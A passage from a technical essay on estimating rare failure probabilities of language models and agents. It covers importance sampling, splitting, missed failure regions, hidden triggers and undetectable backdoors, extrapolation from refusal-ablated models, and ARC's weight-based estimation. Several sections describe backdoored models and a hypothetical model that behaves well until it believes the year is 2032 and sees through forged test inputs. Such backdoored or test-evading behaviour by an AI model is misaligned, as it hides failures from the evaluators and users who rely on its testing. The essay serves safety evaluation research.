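Both bounds become small once t is well above the usual spread of ln(g*/g). About e^D samples are therefore necessary and sufficient, up to a factor that depends on this spread. With far fewer samples, the estimate is almost always too low.

Direct sampling is an easy check. Its proposal is the reference distribution, so g*/g equals 1/p for every failure. D is then ln(1/p), and e^D is 1/p, the number of runs for one expected failure. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found the exact condition behind the theorem. The ratio p̂/p converges to 1 if and only if g*/g for a failure drawn from g* becomes negligible compared with n. They also show that a growing number of failures in the sample does not guarantee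 convergence.

For text, D is exactly the sum of the average divergences between the two models' next-token distributions, position by position. The unit is the *nat*, which just means that the logarithms are natural ones. A divergence of 0.05 nats per token is small: it arises if g* gives two tokens equal chances and the proposal splits them 35 to 65. Over a long response it adds up:

| Tokens | Total divergence at 0.05 nats per token | Rough number of samples, e^D | Divergence per token at which direct sampling does as well, for p = 10⁻⁹ |
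|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 3 | 1.0 |
| 200 | 10 | 22,000 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 25 | 7 × 10¹⁰ | 0.04 |
| 2,000 | 100 | 3 × 10⁴³ | 0.01 |

By 500 tokens, the proposal in the table is worse than direct sampling, which needs a billion runs for one expected failure, whatever the sequence length.

Even the 22,000 samples for 200 tokens give very little accuracy. If the log-weights are roughly normal, about half of the failure probability comes from responses that are more than 22,000 times rarer under the proposal than under g*. A sample of 22,000 usually contains none of them, so the estimate is typically half the true probability or less. Two million samples cover about 84% of the failure probability, and a relative error of 10% requires about 5 × 10¹⁰ samples. At p = 10⁻⁹, the proposal therefore needs tens of thousands of times fewer samples than direct sampling to get the order of magnitude right,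 but only about half as many to reach 10% accuracy.

D depends on the unknown g*, so evaluators usually estimate the variance from the sampled weights instead. Chatterjee and Diaconis prove that this is unsound because, for any tolerance, the estimated variance will probably drop below it by some sample size that doesn't depend on the problem. They suggest trusting the importance-sampling estimate only when the largest weight's average share of the total is small, say below 1%. In an example with random paths on a 10-by-10 grid, that share was above 20% with 1,000 samples and tiny with 100,000. This check can still miss failures that the proposal almost never produces.

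### The geometry of many inputs

Reliability engineers ran into the same problem with long lists of random inputs, such as the ground motion at each instant of an earthquake. They usually transform the inputs into independent standard normal variables. A sample with d such coordinates is almost always about √d from the origin. With 1,000 coordinates, the distance averages 31.6 with a standard deviation of 0.7, even though the density is highest at the origin. *Implications of high-dimensional geometry for structural reliability analysis* describes the samples as lying in a very thin shell.

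If a proposal increases the standard deviation of each of the thousand coordinates by 10%, its samples lie about 34.8 from the origin, in a shell that hardly overlaps the original one. Each coordinate adds only 0.0085 nats of KL divergence, but together they add 8.5, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about 5,000. Reducing each standard deviation by 10% is worse, adding 11.9 nats in total.

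This fits the findings of *Importance Sampling in High Dimensions* (Au and Beck, 2002). The paper concludes that proposals centered on a *design point*, the failure closest to the origin, work in high dimensions if the covariance matrix stays close to the identity, so that the proposal moves the samples without stretching or squeezing them. Proposals built around random failures from a preliminary run generally don't work. The shell may explain this, since an earlier failure is already about 32 from the origin, and fresh variation around it, nearly all at right angles to its direction from the origin, carries the new samples out to about 45.

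*Geometric insight into the challenges of solving high-dimensional reliability problems* (Katafygiotis and Zuev, 2008) also examines importance sampling geometrically. Most of the failure probability comes from regions where the density is low but the volume is enormous, as *Reliability analysis of discrete-state performance functions via adaptive sequential sampling* (2022) explains in discussing their work. If we add 999 irrelevant inputs to the five-standard-deviation example, the design point is still 5 from the origin, but practically every failure is about 32 away. The design point is still useful in this example because the boundary is flat and the direction toward the design point is right for every failure. Katafygiotis and Zuev conclude that choosing a suitable proposal is practically impossible when the boundary is strongly curved.

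### When the fitted covariance breaks down

The cross-entropy method learns its proposal distribution from weighted samples instead of deriving it. With normal distributions, this means estimating a mean and a covariance matrix. *Cross-entropy-based importance sampling with failure-informed dimension reduction for rare event simulation* (2020) gives a limit of about 100 dimensions for existing families of proposals.

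In *Phase transition for conditional covariance matrices estimated by importance sampling*, Beh, Morio and Simatos (2026) prove that such estimates are accurate when the sample size n is much larger than dL and useless when n is much smaller, where L is the largest weight w = g*/g in the sample. Each sampled point x contributes a term of size w‖x‖²/n to the estimated covariance, and ‖x‖² is about d, so the point with the largest weight contributes about dL/n. Without weights, a sample size proportional to d would normally be enough.

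L depends partly on λ, the proposal's smallest variance in any direction. In bad cases, the necessary sample size grows like d^(1/λ). Going from 10 dimensions to 100 then multiplies the sample size by 100 if λ = 0.5, and by 10,000 if λ = 0.25. A small λ is a problem for the cross-entropy method because its target proposal is narrow in the direction of failure. For example, a standard normal variable conditioned on exceeding 5 has a variance of only 0.03.

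One of their tests spreads the five-standard-deviation event over 100 inputs. With a single input, the method needed about 4,600 samples in total. With 100 inputs and 10,000 samples for each refit, the ordinary version either failed to converge or gave errors near 100%. A version that adjusts the variance only along the direction of the estimated mean did well, and it also worked on a financial model with 334 inputs and a failure probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. A curved boundary in 334 dimensions, with a probability of 6.6 × 10⁻⁶, remained difficult. The theorem assumes that the event does not become rarer as d grows, so these experiments extend the finding beyond what the researchers proved.

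### Is dimension itself the obstacle?

The event in the 100-input test was no rarer or more complicated than with one input, and the method worked once the fit was slightly restricted. *A critical appraisal of reliability estimation procedures for high dimensions* (2004) had already noted that some Monte Carlo methods can handle very many dimensions. Beh, Flayac and colleagues prove that, for a flat boundary, the divergence of the best normal proposal tends to ½ ln(2π/e), about 0.42 nats, as the event gets rarer. This divergence doesn't depend on the number of dimensions. Whether anything similar holds for other shapes is an open question.

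However, a low divergence does not guarantee a precise estimate. The best normal proposal by this measure is so narrow that its weights have infinite variance. The researchers conjecture that direct sampling may converge faster once it has enough samples to converge. Shifting the mean without changing the variance gives a higher divergence, 1.6 nats, but needs only the 570 samples calculated earlier to reach 10% relative error.

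Shifting in the wrong direction greatly increases the number of samples needed. If the direction is off by an angle θ, the divergence D rises by m² sin²θ/2, where m is the average distance of the failures along the right direction, here 5.19. The number of samples needed, roughly e^D, is 5 with the right direction, 140 at 30 degrees off and 120,000 at 60 degrees. At 90 degrees, the best option is not to shift at all, which is direct sampling and needs about 3.5 million samples.

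Dimension matters when the evaluator has to learn the direction of the shift. If the shift is the average of k failures drawn from g*, its random error adds about 1/(2k) nats for every input, relevant or not. With 1,000 inputs and 100 failures, that is 5 nats, which multiplies the number of samples needed by about 150. The *effective dimension*, the number of directions that determine whether the system fails, may be only one, but the error still accumulates over all 1,000 inputs unless the method can leave the other directions unshifted.

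Sequences can behave in the same way. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. A proposal that makes every toss 90% likely to land heads has a total divergence of about 1.6 nats, so e^D is about 5, despite the hundred steps. (Chatterjee and Diaconis use this example too, but their 2015 preprint miscalculates it, giving 10²⁸ samples instead of 5.)

For a language model, the total change that a perfect proposal has to make is also limited. The divergence of g* from the target model over the whole response is ln(1/p), which at p = 10⁻⁹ is 20.7 nats whether the response has 20 tokens or 20,000. A perfect proposal therefore makes a smaller average change per token in longer responses. Long responses are hard because learned proposals also change tokens unrelated to the failure, and those changes accumulate.

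Each method that has helped limits such changes. Angell and colleagues switch back to the target model after the first few tokens, so the length of the rest doesn't matter. RareTrap describes a whole prompt with 200 random numbers, but this also determines which prompts it can study. Iterative Unalignment uses a proposal that depends on the context, so it can in principle learn to leave unimportant tokens alone.

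How well it does so over long responses is unclear. In tests by Yang and colleagues on GPT-2 Small, going from 10 tokens to 50 raised the number of samples needed from about 350 to 1,100. Two lengths are too few to tell whether that number grows exponentially, in which case 500 tokens would take about 400 million samples, or follows a power law, in which case they would take fewer than 6,000.

### What splitting gives up

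Splitting avoids ratios of token probabilities. In the Weighted Ensemble method of Liu and colleagues, the target model writes N partial responses, called *walkers*, and pauses at fixed checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the method sorts the walkers into bins using a signal such as the model's internal activations. It copies walkers in sparse bins, drops some from crowded ones, and divides each bin's total probability weight equally among the walkers left in it. No weight can exceed 1, and the estimate is unbiased even if the bins are poorly chosen.

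Poor bins do raise the variance. For large N, it is a sum over checkpoints and bins of terms of the form

(π²/α) × (U + V)/N,

where π is the bin's probability under the target model and α is its share of the walkers. U measures how much a walker's chance of eventual failure changes on the way to the next checkpoint, and V how much that chance differs among walkers in the same bin. (The starting point contributes only a U term.) A stretch of text that has no bearing on the failure adds nothing to U. But each checkpoint with badly sorted bins adds to V, so a long response can still accumulate error.

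Like splitting with levels, the method depends on a signal that shows when a response is getting closer to failure. Suppose a failure takes three unusual steps, each with a chance of one in 1,000, and the bins separate walkers by how many steps they have completed. Around 300,000 walkers at each of the three stages give a relative error of 10%, while direct sampling needs 10¹¹ complete responses for the same error. If the failure instead depends on one token with probability 10⁻⁹, and nothing earlier in the response indicates that it is coming, the walkers almost never produce it and splitting has no advantage over direct sampling. Importance sampling could make that token more likely.

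### Long agent runs

No one seems to have published a test of these methods on complete agent runs in 2026, although agents are a large part of the motivation for them. Yang and colleagues begin their paper by discussing agents that delete databases or leak data, but the longest responses they tested had 50 tokens.

An agent that plans, calls tools and writes code can easily produce 50,000 tokens in a run. A proposal that alters every token can change each by only 0.0002 nats on average if the total is to stay within 10 nats. Changing only the decisions that matter is far more promising. Suppose an agent deletes important data only if it makes three particular mistakes, each with a chance of one in 1,000, and a proposal raises each chance to one half. One run in eight then fails, every failure has the same weight, and about 700 runs are enough to estimate the failure rate with a relative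 error of 10%. The text between the decisions can be any length, and the tools' replies don't affect the weight if they depend only on what the agent does.

That calculation assumes that the evaluator knows which decisions matter. Suppose there are 100 places where the agent makes a mistake once in 1,000 times, and the evaluator can't tell which three lead to the deletion. Raising the probability of a mistake to one half at all 100 gives a divergence of about 69 nats, which is far too large to be practical. The best common probability is about 3%, which reduces the divergence to 13 nats, so e^D is about 460,000. For an evaluator who knows the three places, e^D is 8. Direct sampling would need a billion runs to expect one failure, so the common setting is still a large improvement.

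Splitting doesn't require anyone to specify the decisions in advance, but it does require copying a run partway through. For a chatbot, this only involves copying some text, but for an agent it involves saving and restoring the files, databases and web sessions the agent has changed. That is feasible in a sandbox but often impossible with live services.

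## Failure regions that no sample reaches

Suppose that in the five-standard-deviation example, failure occurs when the standard normal variable is below −5 as well as when it is above 5. The true failure probability doubles to 5.73 × 10⁻⁷, but an evaluator who doesn't know about the lower region still uses the proposal centered at 5. The estimator remains unbiased, but the proposal produces a value below −5 with probability 7.6 × 10⁻²⁴. If each run has 10,000 samples, only about one run in 10¹⁹ contains such a value. Nearly all the others estimate the probability of the upper region alone, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2.7 to 3.0 × 10⁻⁷.

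In the exceptional run, the value below −5 has a weight of at least 1.9 × 10¹⁶, and the estimated probability is about two trillion or more. The average over all runs is correct only because these impossibly large estimates offset the low ones.

| | Typical run of 10,000 samples | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability | 2.87 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.73 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Relative error of the estimate | 2.4% | 3.3 billion |
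| Effective sample size as a share of the failures | 30% | 2 × 10⁻²³ |

A defensive mixture doesn't help at this budget. If a tenth of the samples come from the reference distribution, the chance that any of them falls below −5 is about 0.03%. An evaluator who knew about both failure regions could use an equal mixture of proposals at 5 and −5. This would need 570 samples for 10% relative error, the same number as the one-sided problem.

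*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this result. Failure occurs when the variable is above γ or below −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centered at γ. As γ grows, the estimator's true relative variance grows exponentially. Unless the number of samples also grows exponentially, the estimate approaches the probability of failure above γ and leaves out failures below −kγ. A longer treatment, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), shows that the relative variance calculated from the samples grows only in proportion to γ, so the estimator looks efficient.

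The missed side can also hold most of the failure probability. If failures start at −4 instead of −5, the true probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so the estimate is about 110 times too low, but its error bar is just as small.

Methods that learn where to sample can miss a failure region on their own. Arief and colleagues tested several on a problem with two normally distributed inputs, two separate failure regions and failure probabilities as low as about 10⁻²⁴. The cross-entropy method with a single normal proposal found only one region, and its estimates were about 50% too low even though its reported relative error was mostly below 5%. Adaptive splitting gave estimates that were 30% to 40% too low. The cross-entropy method with a mixture of two normals did well, but choosing two required knowing the number of regions.

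### Why the usual diagnostics look healthy

The effective sample size and the confidence interval are both computed from the sampled weights, so neither can reflect a region that the proposal never reaches. In the two-sided example, the effective sample size of the failures in a typical run is 30% of the number of failures, three times the target that Yang and colleagues set when training a proposal.

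Yang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small discrete example in which the proposal concentrates on one side of the event. Most batches miss the other side, so estimates of χ² fall far below its true value. But estimates of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which are averaged over failures drawn from the proposal, cluster close to the true value.

That divergence is easy to measure partly because it is insensitive to missing failure regions. If a proposal misses half of the failure probability, the divergence rises by only ln 2, or 0.69 nats. Calculating the divergence also requires the failure probability p, and using an estimate that is half the true value cancels the ln 2 exactly. The divergence can still help keep training stable, but it can't show that a proposal covers every kind of failure.

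Random walks have a similar weakness. A standard check, the Gelman–Rubin diagnostic, compares the variation between several walks with the variation within each, so walks that all stay in the same ordinary region will agree. When Yang and colleagues ran the tilted random walk on their rare tokens, they discarded any tilt whose diagnostic exceeded the usual limit of 1.1, but they warn that walks can pass this check without reaching the event.

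### Scores that give no warning

The methods in the two-sided example could follow gradual changes in the density and in the distance to the threshold. A hidden trigger may produce no gradual change to follow. Suppose each prompt contains a random eight-character hexadecimal code, and a model misbehaves only when the code is one particular string. The probability of misbehavior is 16⁻⁸, or about 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

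If the score rose with each additional matching character, counting from the left, splitting could use eight levels, each with a conditional probability of 1/16. Under the ideal assumptions, 12,000 particles and 96,000 evaluations would give a relative error of 10%. If the score rises only when the whole code matches, there are no intermediate levels, and the evaluator needs about 430 billion direct samples for the same error.

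A single artificial neuron can produce the silent version. A *ReLU* (rectified linear unit) outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If m is the number of matching characters, a ReLU with input m − 7.5 outputs 0 until all eight match, then 0.5. Its gradient is zero on every prompt that doesn't trigger it, so a gradient-based proposal has no direction to follow. The neuron's input does rise with each match, but a sampler could use it only by looking inside the network and knowing which neuron to watch.

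When all failures are of this kind, the estimate is usually zero, as it often was in Wu and Hilton's experiments, and a zero at least gives the evaluator a reason to doubt it. The estimate is more misleading when the model also fails in ordinary, gradual ways. The search finds those failures, and the evaluator gets a positive estimate with a narrow interval, neither of which accounts for the failures caused by the trigger.

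### Backdoors that nobody can find

Someone can also hide a trigger deliberately. A *backdoor* is a planted rule that makes a model misbehave on inputs with a certain property and act normally otherwise. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows that whoever trains a model can make a backdoor undetectable, in two senses that rest on different assumptions.

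Their more general construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The altered model checks each input for a valid signature and misbehaves if it finds one. If the signature scheme is secure, an evaluator who can only query the model can't distinguish it from the original with any feasible amount of computation. With the stronger construction, even an evaluator who has the weights and the training data can't feasibly detect the change. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This construction relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and applies to particular algorithms that learn from randomly generated features, not to language models in general.

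These results don't make an estimate of p wrong. An evaluator with query access can draw from the reference distribution, so a trigger that appeared there once in a billion inputs would be detectable with a few billion queries. An undetectable trigger must be far rarer than that, so it adds a negligible amount to p. The danger comes from the person with the key, who can send signed inputs at will, which changes the input distribution.

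The results do rule out a fast method that finds every failure region in every network, because such a method could forge digital signatures when applied to a network that checks them.

In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves a limit on attackers who influence training only through the labels of poisoned examples. A training procedure that installs a trigger rule from labeled examples has, in effect, learned the rule from them, so a defender with the weights and equally many labeled examples can recover the rule by running the same procedure. It also follows that attackers can't use this method to install rules that are too hard to learn.

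Kaneko tested two rules, each dependent on a secret key, in four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's reconstruction rose together when the key was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard. The theorem does not cover attackers who write the rule directly into the weights or control the randomness of training.

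For rare-event estimation, the important condition is that the defender already has labeled examples of the trigger. Kaneko notes that access to the weights doesn't supply these examples and an attacker can make them hard to obtain. An evaluator who has never seen the failure has to find it first.

### Finding every dominating point

One reply is to stop relying on samples to discover the failure regions. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, find them by optimization. With independent standard normal inputs, their procedure is:

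1. Find the failure a closest to the origin, which is also the most probable one.
2. Set aside every point x with a·(x − a) ≥ 0, meaning every point on or beyond the plane through a at right angles to its direction from the origin.
3. Find the closest failure among the remaining points, and repeat until none is left.

The points found this way are called *dominating points*. The final proposal is an equal mixture of r normal distributions, one centered at each dominating point. Every failure lies beyond the plane of some dominating point a, so its weight is at most r e^(−‖a‖²/2), and no failure can have an unexpectedly large weight. In the two-sided example, the procedure finds one threshold, then the other, and stops.

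The search is possible because a ReLU network is piecewise linear. Each neuron is either on or off, and once every neuron's state is fixed, the output is a linear function of the input. A *mixed integer program* represents these states as yes-or-no variables and the rest of the network as linear constraints. The solver works with the network's equations, so it can search even where the score is flat. Bai and colleagues prove that the resulting estimator is logarithmically efficient as the failure threshold rises, for inputs that follow a normal distribution or a mixture of normal distributions.

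Their largest test on real data used a classifier of telescope images with ten input features and two hidden layers of 20 neurons. They added random noise to one correctly classified input and estimated how often the prediction changed. The network had 217 dominating points, and a random forest trained on the same data had 53. With 50,000 samples per estimate, the confidence intervals were narrow. The solver had also established that no failures remained outside the regions it had covered, which narrow intervals alone would not show.

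Forty neurons have about a trillion possible on-off patterns. Solvers can skip most of them, but in the worst case the work grows exponentially with the number of neurons. GPT-2 Small, which is small by current standards, has about 37,000 feed-forward neurons per token. Its attention layers aren't piecewise linear, and its inputs are discrete tokens. The method therefore offers a guarantee for small controllers and classifiers, but not for language models.

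### Settling for an upper bound

Arief and colleagues' Deep-PrAE (Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation) applies the same search to a small network that the evaluator trains, so the system under test can be a black box. It is designed to give an upper bound on p and relies on *orthogonal monotonicity*, meaning that if an input causes a failure, so does any input at least as extreme in every coordinate.

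Under this assumption, if a sample is safe, so is every input that is no more extreme in any coordinate. Each safe sample therefore gives a box of safe inputs. The region outside these boxes contains every failure and may also contain safe inputs, but its jagged boundary creates many dominating points. The evaluator therefore trains a ReLU classifier on the samples and tightens its threshold until every input it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes. Importance sampling then estimates the probability of the inputs not classified as safe, which is at least p. A poor classifier makes this upper bound looser but still valid.

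In the test with two failure regions, the bounds always contained the true value. Using the boxes directly gave 64 dominating points where two were enough, and an upper bound up to a hundred times looser. In a driving test, an automated car followed a lead car, and 15 random inputs controlled the lead car's acceleration. Arief and colleagues describe this problem as only close to monotone. Deep-PrAE needed 42 dominating points, compared with 5,644 for the boxes. They calculate that 1,000 simulations, or about 400 seconds, would be enough to assess whether the crash rate was below 10⁻⁸, while direct sampling would take 3.7 months. Direct sampling produced no crashes, so there is no independent value to check the bounds against.

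The boxes also become less useful as the number of inputs grows. If two random points have d independent coordinates, the chance that the first is at least as extreme as the second in every coordinate is 2⁻ᵈ, or about one in 33,000 for 15 inputs and one in 10³⁰ for 100. The theorem on how loose the bound can be includes a term that shrinks roughly as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of samples, so halving that term with 15 inputs takes about 33,000 times as many samples.

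The assumption has no natural meaning for text, since one prompt is not more extreme than another in every word. A hidden trigger violates it by creating an isolated failure surrounded by safe inputs. That failure can lie inside a box that the method counts as safe, and the "upper bound" can then be too low. Bousquet likewise finds that the only known deterministic bounds in engineering rest on geometric conditions that are hard to check. Even a statistical method for mapping a conservative safe region took about 200 runs of the full model on an industrial problem with two inputs.

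### Checks that can expose a missed region

Without a guarantee, an evaluator can test the estimator on failures whose probability is known. Yang and colleagues use token events to do this for one simple kind of failure. A broader test would plant many kinds, including exact triggers, and keep them secret from whoever designs the proposal distribution. If the method recovers all 30 planted failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 10% of failures of those kinds, but it gives no bound for other kinds.

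Fine-tuning a model to fail on a trigger may also make it misbehave on inputs without the trigger. If the trigger has probability 10⁻⁷ and the model misbehaves on one ordinary input in 10,000, these unintended failures outnumber the planted ones a thousand to one. Code around the model can instead replace its answer when the trigger appears, which keeps the probability exact. But the model's gradients and activations then don't reflect the planted failure, so this approach tests only methods that work from outputs.

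Another check is to build several proposals independently, with different surrogates or search methods, then compare their estimates and calculate the weights of one proposal's failures under another. The weights are needed because the estimates can agree even when each proposal misses failures. In the two-sided example, the proposals at 5 and −5 both give an estimate of 2.87 × 10⁻⁷, though each misses half of the failures. A failure at −5 has a weight of 1.9 × 10¹⁶ under the proposal at 5, which shows that this proposal misses the failures near −5.

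A modest number of direct samples is a useful third proposal. If failures start at −4 on the lower side, 100,000 direct samples will contain about three failures from that side, while the estimate from the proposal at 5 predicts only 0.03 failures in total.

Repeating the estimate helps only if the proposal is retrained each time. Yang and colleagues drew 500 batches from each trained proposal, so for any single event their 95th-percentile error reflects variation from sampling but not from training. On planted failures, the evaluator can measure the worst errors across retrained proposals. On real failures the true probability is unknown, but a missed region nearly always makes the estimate too low, so the highest estimates deserve the most attention, provided that no single weight dominates them. In the example with failures below −4, runs that find only the upper side give 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and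 runs that find only the lower side give 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. Averaging their logarithms gives a figure ten times too low, while the higher estimate is within 1% of the true value. Likewise, in the driving test, two of the methods without guarantees gave higher estimates than the others, and Arief and colleagues took this as evidence that the lower estimates had missed something.

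## Estimates that do not need to observe the failure

Importance sampling, splitting and control variates reduce the variance of an estimate while keeping it correct on average, or nearly so. But if a run produces no failures, its estimate is zero. Other methods can give a positive estimate without observing a failure, because they measure something more common and extrapolate, as quadratic logit decomposition and Gaussian logit difference did for rare tokens. If the extrapolation is wrong, however, the estimate is biased, and more samples won't correct it.

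A biased estimate can still be worth using. With p = 10⁻⁹ and a million runs, direct sampling almost always gives an estimate of zero, so an estimate that is always three times too high would be far more useful. However, it is hard to know whether an estimate is too high by a factor of three or three thousand.

### Extrapolating from the worst prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the failure probability p(x) of each prompt x, taken over the model's random responses. A developer has tested m prompts and wants to know how bad the worst of n deployment prompts will be, where n is much larger. Each prompt gets a score

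ψ = −ln(−ln p(x)),

which rises with p(x) and has no upper or lower limit. Extreme value theory, the part of statistics that deals with maxima and minima, shows that the largest values of many random quantities follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel type, for which the logarithm of the tail probability is a straight line:

ln Pr(score > ψ) = aψ + b, with a below zero.

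They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test. Setting the tail probability to 1/n and converting the score back gives

q(n) = exp(−C n^(−k)), with k = −1/a and C = e^(b/a),

where q(n) is the failure probability that one prompt in n exceeds.

Suppose the fit to 1,000 prompts gives q(100) = 10⁻⁸ and q(1,000) = 10⁻⁴. Every tenfold increase in n then halves the exponent, so the forecast is 1% for the worst of 10,000 prompts, 10% for the worst of 100,000 and 32% for the worst of a million. The ten highest scores cover only the range from one prompt in 100 to one in 1,000, so small errors in the fit can change the forecast considerably. If q(1,000) had been 10⁻⁵, with q(100) unchanged, the forecast for 100,000 prompts would be 1.1% instead of 10%.

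The main experiments concerned instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 generated prompts for each. To keep the measurements easy, p(x) was usually the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass of the model. The researchers also wrote 100,000 system prompts (standing instructions from a developer) and measured how often each led Claude 3.5 Sonnet to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that would increase its power. They forecast from 100 to 1,000 prompts to between 10,000 and 90,000 for the worst prompt, a range of 10 to 900 times, and compared the results with a normal distribution fitted to all the scores. The average errors, in orders of magnitude, were:

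| What they forecast | Fit to the ten highest scores | Normal fit to all scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful instructions: failure probability of the worst prompt | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Harmful instructions: share of prompts above a set failure probability | 0.76–0.84 | 3.3–4.0 |
| Harmful instructions: chance of at least one failure, from 1,000 test prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned answers: failure probability of the worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
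| Misaligned answers: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts for the worst harmful prompt were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% were off by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. The method underestimated 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the normal fit, so it tends to overestimate the risk, which is the safer error.

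In a more realistic test, the researchers drew 100 or 500 responses to each of 10,000 prompts and checked them for a keyword. Estimates for the worst prompt were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, partly because these failure probabilities were much larger. The test required at least a million responses. Jones and colleagues suggest using importance sampling to estimate each p(x) with fewer, which would combine the two approaches.

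The method replaces the sampling guarantee with an assumption that the line stays straight beyond the test data. A developer can check this within the data by fitting the line to 100 prompts and forecasting the worst of the other 900. Such a check cannot detect a hidden trigger that is absent from the test prompts. If one prompt in 100,000 makes the model fail every time and the rest follow the line, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing it, in which case the line will still look straight.

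### Extrapolating from a less safe model

In 2026, Pernice and Aranguri described a way to extrapolate across models instead of prompts, which they call *logit path extrapolation*. It needs a second version of the target model in which the failure is common. At every token, the software blends the two models' logits:

blended logits = α × target model's logits + (1 − α) × less safe model's logits.

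At α = 1 this is the target model, and at α = 0 it is the less safe one. Their target model was Qwen 3 4B, and the less safe version was a copy with the internal direction associated with refusals removed. For each harmful request, the method works as follows:

1. Start at α = 0.95 and reduce it in steps of 0.05, drawing ten responses each time, until at least half of them comply with the request.
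2. Go back toward α = 1, drawing between 13 and 100 responses at each step, until none comply.
3. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate, and read off its value at α = 1.

Pernice and Aranguri observed the straight line empirically, at compliance rates below 50%. It might hold because, when the choice between complying and refusing depends on a single token, blending the logits makes the log-odds of complying exactly linear in α, and the log-odds of a small probability nearly equal its logarithm. Suppose the less safe model complies 90% of the time and the target model once in 100,000. At α = 0.3, the blend complies about 13% of the time, so 100 responses are enough to measure the rate. Real responses involve many such choices, so a straight line is not guaranteed.

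Pernice and Aranguri's main result is that the method ranked requests as well as direct sampling did, with up to 30 times fewer responses. They took HarmBench requests that produced no compliance in 100 responses and split them by whether 100,000 responses contained any. They then scored each method by the chance that it gave a higher estimate to a randomly chosen request from the group with compliance than to one from the group without. Multiplying every estimate by 1,000 would not change this score, so the result doesn't show that the method's probabilities are accurate, and the saving is not a gain in the sense used so far.

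The method also beat a basic version of importance sampling that used the less safe model itself as the proposal. Comparing it with the tuned proposal of Angell and colleagues would be more informative.

Random error is a fairly small problem for the extrapolation. If five compliance rates measured between α = 0.5 and α = 0.7 each have a relative error of 30%, the standard error at α = 1 is a factor of about 2.2. A second kind of failure can cause a larger error. Suppose one kind of compliance has a probability of 10⁻⁶ in the target model and becomes much more common when refusals are removed, while another kind has a probability of 10⁻⁵ in both models and in every blend. A few hundred responses will almost never include the second kind, so the measured rates will fit the line well, but the estimate will be 11 times too low.

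An evaluator could test the line by drawing many more responses at values of α close to 1. The blends can also serve as proposals for importance sampling, because their token probabilities are known exactly. A blend at α = 0.9 should be close enough to the target model to keep the weights moderate for short responses, and the weighted estimate would not depend on the line.

### Estimating from the weights

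The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has a more ambitious aim: to estimate a failure probability by analyzing the network's weights, without relying on a sample of its behavior. Its argument has six premises:

1. Testers can't find some failures by searching for inputs. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032, and that notices the inconsistencies in any forged news articles.
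2. Testers can still define a distribution that occasionally produces such inputs, for instance by randomizing every detail of the articles that they can't make convincing.
3. The mechanism behind the failure is in the weights, so an algorithm that analyzes them can estimate how often it will operate.
4. Every network has a description of its structure, not much longer than its weights, that allows an algorithm to estimate its average output at least as well as sampling does.
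5. Another algorithm can build this description while the network trains, with about as much computation as the training takes.
6. Trained networks have a lot of structure, so an estimator that keeps up with sampling on every network would do far better than sampling on trained ones.

If all this is true, developers could train a model to reduce the probability of a failure that nobody has ever seen it commit.

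ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates how structure can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Direct sampling needs about 10¹⁸ runs to produce one catastrophe. An algorithm that uses this structure can estimate each condition's probability separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

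The claim that an adequate description always exists is the *matching sampling principle*. To state it precisely, ARC gives the network a random context c as well as a random input x, and asks for the average output over x in each context. For every architecture there should be an estimator that, given the weights and a suitable description,

- takes no longer, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs of the network;
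- has a squared error, averaged over contexts, of at most ε² times the average variance of the output, which is what 1/ε² direct samples would achieve; and
- is "mechanistic".

The context is there to prevent cheating. Without it, the description could simply contain the answer.

ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but roughly it means that the estimator must deduce its answer from the network's structure. If a network outputs 1 on a hundred random inputs, the sampling estimate is that it nearly always outputs 1. A mechanistic estimator can't generalize from those outputs until it has found a reason for the pattern. The argument that it can still match sampling is that any surprising average must have a cause. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs when a simple calculation predicts 50%. Some of its parts may share inputs, in which case the description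 can include that fact. Or perhaps only ten bits matter and the 49% is an accident, in which case the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations of those bits.

For rare failures, however, matching direct sampling is a very low standard. With p = 10⁻⁹ and a million runs, the permitted squared error is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁹ = 10⁻¹⁵, which corresponds to an error of about 3 × 10⁻⁸. An algorithm that always answers zero is off by only 10⁻⁹, so it easily meets the standard. The principle is therefore useful here only if estimators are far more accurate than direct sampling on trained networks, or if they can also match better samplers. Hilton says that the strongest forms of the conjecture cover every sampling method, including importance sampling. An algorithm that always answers zero would not match an importance sampler with a relative error of 10%.

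### Results on random networks

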